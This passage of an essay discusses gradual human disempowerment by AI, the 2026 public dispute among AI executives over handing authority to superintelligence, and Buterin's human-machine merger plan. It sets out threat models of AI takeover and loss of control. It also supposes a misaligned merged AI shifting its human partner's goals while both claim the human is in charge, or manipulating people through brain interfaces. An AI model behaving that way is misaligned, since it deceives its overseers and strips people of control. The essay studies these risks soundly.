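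The argument about competition doesn't depend on novels, which aren't evidence of what AIs will do. Suppose two groups of investors start with equal wealth. One lets its AIs reinvest everything without approval and earns 20% a year, while the other has a person approve each decision and earns 10%. After thirty years the cautious group owns about 7% of their combined wealth, although nobody has attacked it or taken anything from it.

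### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen to a whole society. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human labour and thought. If AIs supply both, people lose much of their influence even if they keep the vote.

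In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. If AIs did the work, people might still live well on investments or government payments, but a growing share of the economy would serve other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The worse case is absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities.

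Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States that are funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AIs as police would need its citizens even less.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its believers had nobody left to spread it. AIs could keep spreading such an ideology after it had ruined the people who believed it.

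Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. For example, a government that taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income protects people against lost wages, but it also makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

Having many independent powers makes the problem harder. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* imagines company directors who overrule their AI and watch the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. Armies face the same pressure, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. A country that gives up some of AI's benefits to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think limits on AI's influence need international coordination, and admit that nobody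 has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

A singleton could end competition between states, but its ruler might not need the population either. People would then lose the same influence and have no other country to turn to.

Mohseni's model limits people's share of resources to the fraction of output an AI would lose without them. Mohseni also asks when that share would leave people worse off than before AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of the world's resources to live as well as they used to. But if an AI could produce 95% of its output without them, trade alone would get them at most 5% of the resources. They would then need either an AI that cared about them or a way to threaten it with serious losses, and the same threat matters less to an AI that can produce more.

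### Is this a separate danger?

In gradual disempowerment, unlike in a takeover, every AI may do what its owner asks, and people may agree to each step because it makes them richer or safer. Delegation alone isn't disempowerment, since people already leave many decisions to pilots and surgeons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people lose their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it.

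*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, makes the most detailed case against treating loss of control without a takeover as a separate danger. It argues that even if wages disappear, some people will own the companies and receive the profits. They can have AIs invest the money, and governments can tax whatever the AIs earn for themselves. If the AIs are aligned, this leaves power with a small number of people rather than with no one. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful superintelligent advisers where their rivalry was heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power despite solved alignment at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

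That figure is a guess, but the argument about owners is strong. In the example of the two groups of investors, the winners are still human, and they lose control only if their AIs stop acting for them or they stop caring what the AIs do. The notes describe how they could stop caring. People might come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the long-term risks, and those who objected might become a shrinking minority. For most citizens, though, it may not matter much whether power goes to AIs or to a few dozen owners, and pluralists set out to prevent both outcomes.

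People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leaving out feedback that could slow or reverse it. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise, and the conflict could change how societies adopt AI long before the technology is finished. This makes a smooth, gradual loss of power less likely. But strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot, so resistance has much better prospects before AIs replace workers and soldiers.

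Some people think handing over control could be good. According to the same notes, people are selfish and often incompetent, and refusing to let aligned AIs make decisions could be "a grave mistake". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity might keep control over the things people care about without controlling AI. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon but may still get the result they wanted. The comparison is limited, because the patient chose the surgeon and will regain control after waking up.

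### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies argued about this in public in late 2026. On 25 November, in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use once the evidence shows the cars are safer than human drivers.

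Mills linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

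Rival executives had publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball said that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects one thinks it would be good.

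Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive a car or design a cancer drug by itself. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his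 earlier remarks.

Both sides publicly say they want people to govern. They also sell competing products, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before, so their statements are weak evidence of what any of them will do. The claim about Anthropic's employees comes from unnamed sources, but the attitude does exist in the industry. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

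Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task may be hard to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Each of these is a task, but a politician who always accepts the answers holds office without making the decisions. Rivals who promise that AI will remain a tool have the same problem, because a company or army may gain an advantage by leaving decisions to AI.

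### Joining the machines

Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make people "like pet Labradors", Mills reports, but he has backed technology meant to keep people ahead by adding computing power to the human brain. Buterin makes a similar proposal, which he doesn't claim to have invented. He wants superintelligence to develop as a close combination of people and machines, so that people are part of it rather than its pets.

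The first stage needs only ordinary software. Developers would build AI tools that a person keeps steering. An artist and a program, for example, would improve each other's changes to a picture, instead of the artist typing one request and accepting the result. Buterin also mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI into separate parts for planning, acting and interpreting the world, with people giving feedback between them.

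After that, people and machines would exchange information faster. *d/acc* lists virtual reality, sensors that read the electrical signals in muscles, and brain-computer interfaces. Buterin expects these interfaces to cut the time for an exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and thinks they could also let people share thoughts with each other in more detail. Biologists might improve the brain itself. Eventually people might upload their minds to run as programs on computers.

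He thinks this would keep people in charge and also reduce the risk of takeover. If people give feedback at every step, they have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, so it is less likely to carry out a plan nobody wanted. Enhanced people would also be better able to resist a hostile AI that thought a thousand times faster than an ordinary human. Uploaded people could keep backup copies of themselves, which would make them much harder to kill. The plan also gives AI developers something profitable to build, whereas people worried about safety mostly tell them to stop.

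Buterin's recent remarks are more about habits than implants. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the risk of relying too much on automated systems, and why learning and thinking for oneself may become more important as AI improves. This fits the first stage of his plan, because a person who no longer understands the work can't usefully steer the tool. The paper also discusses "sanctuary technology", which would provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

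### Would it come in time?

Brain-computer interfaces are far behind AI. Implants have so far mainly restored lost abilities, by helping people with paralysis move a cursor or produce speech, and haven't made anyone superintelligent. Chen (2026), in *The AI Gilded Age Is Coming for the Human Mind*, reports that a former OpenAI researcher has joined a startup that promises "telepathy" without surgery but doesn't yet have a working product. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026 and was speeding up work on the next model. A company can copy a software agent thousands of times in a day, whereas each implant needs a patient, a surgeon and months of practice.

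If superintelligence arrives by about 2030, as Buterin thought possible, even a two-year soft pause would leave very little time for brain-computer interfaces to progress from moving a cursor to letting a person share a mind with a machine. AI might speed up brain research, but only once it was very capable, and until the interfaces were ready people would have to control it without them. The later stages therefore could only happen in a world that had already survived the arrival of superintelligence or delayed it for a long time. The tools of the first stage could help much sooner.

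### Would the human part slow it down?

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from autonomous agents. That would give Buterin's tools an early advantage, but it might not last. In chess, a person working with a computer could for some years beat the best computers playing alone, but today the person adds little or nothing.

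Faster communication won't solve this if the person's thinking takes most of the time. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and an AI needs one second for each, so it would take 17 minutes alone. If a person spends 5 seconds communicating and 10 seconds thinking at every step, the job takes almost four and a half hours. A perfect brain-computer interface would remove the 5 seconds, but the job would still take about three hours. If the person instead used an ordinary keyboard and checked only every hundredth step, it would take 19 minutes.

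Competitors would therefore gain much more by checking less often than by buying better interfaces. Only uploading would remove the limit on how fast people think. Buterin's safety argument depends on frequent checks, so the merger faces the same pressure that he thinks would end human command in Star Trek. Rules could require the checks, and users could insist on them if they had to pay for any harm their AI did, but someone would have to enforce those rules on every serious competitor.

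### Would the result still be human?

An uploaded person would start with human values, including many that nobody knows how to write down for an AI, which is an advantage over building a mind from nothing. But competition could change uploaded minds too, as in Bostrom's example of minds that give up art and affection to multiply faster. Kulveit and colleagues cite Robin Hanson, who imagined an economy of uploads made up mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people.

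Before uploading, a merged mind would include an AI that someone had to align. If the AI did nearly all the thinking and was slightly misaligned, it could shift its human partner's goals toward its own, and both might sincerely report that the human was in charge. Buterin acknowledges that brain-computer interfaces read from and write to people's minds. A misaligned AI with that access could manipulate people far more directly than through conversation. Merging therefore can't replace alignment, although the early tools might give people more chances to notice when an AI goes wrong.

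Human values are also no guarantee of good behaviour. A merged mind could belong to a dictator.

### Who goes first?

Buterin recognises that augmentation may be irreversible and may give powerful people an advantage over everyone else, so he wants a security-conscious open-source movement to lead the work instead of companies with secret designs. He also says there is already a divide between people who can use ChatGPT and people who can't, and that independent superintelligent AIs would make all these problems worse.

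The comparison with ChatGPT understates the danger. Someone without a chatbot can start using one and soon catch up, but someone whose mind works a thousand times faster could use each month's lead to improve further, much as a leading AI could upset a balance of power. An uploaded person might also run a million copies of themselves, all with the same loyalties. That person could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if no AI were misaligned, and unenhanced people would have as little to bargain with as they would against an independent AI.

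A gradual merger open to everyone would be much safer, because many people would gain similar abilities at about the same time. Published designs would help, but uploads also need chips and electricity, which are expensive and already belong mostly to a few companies and governments.
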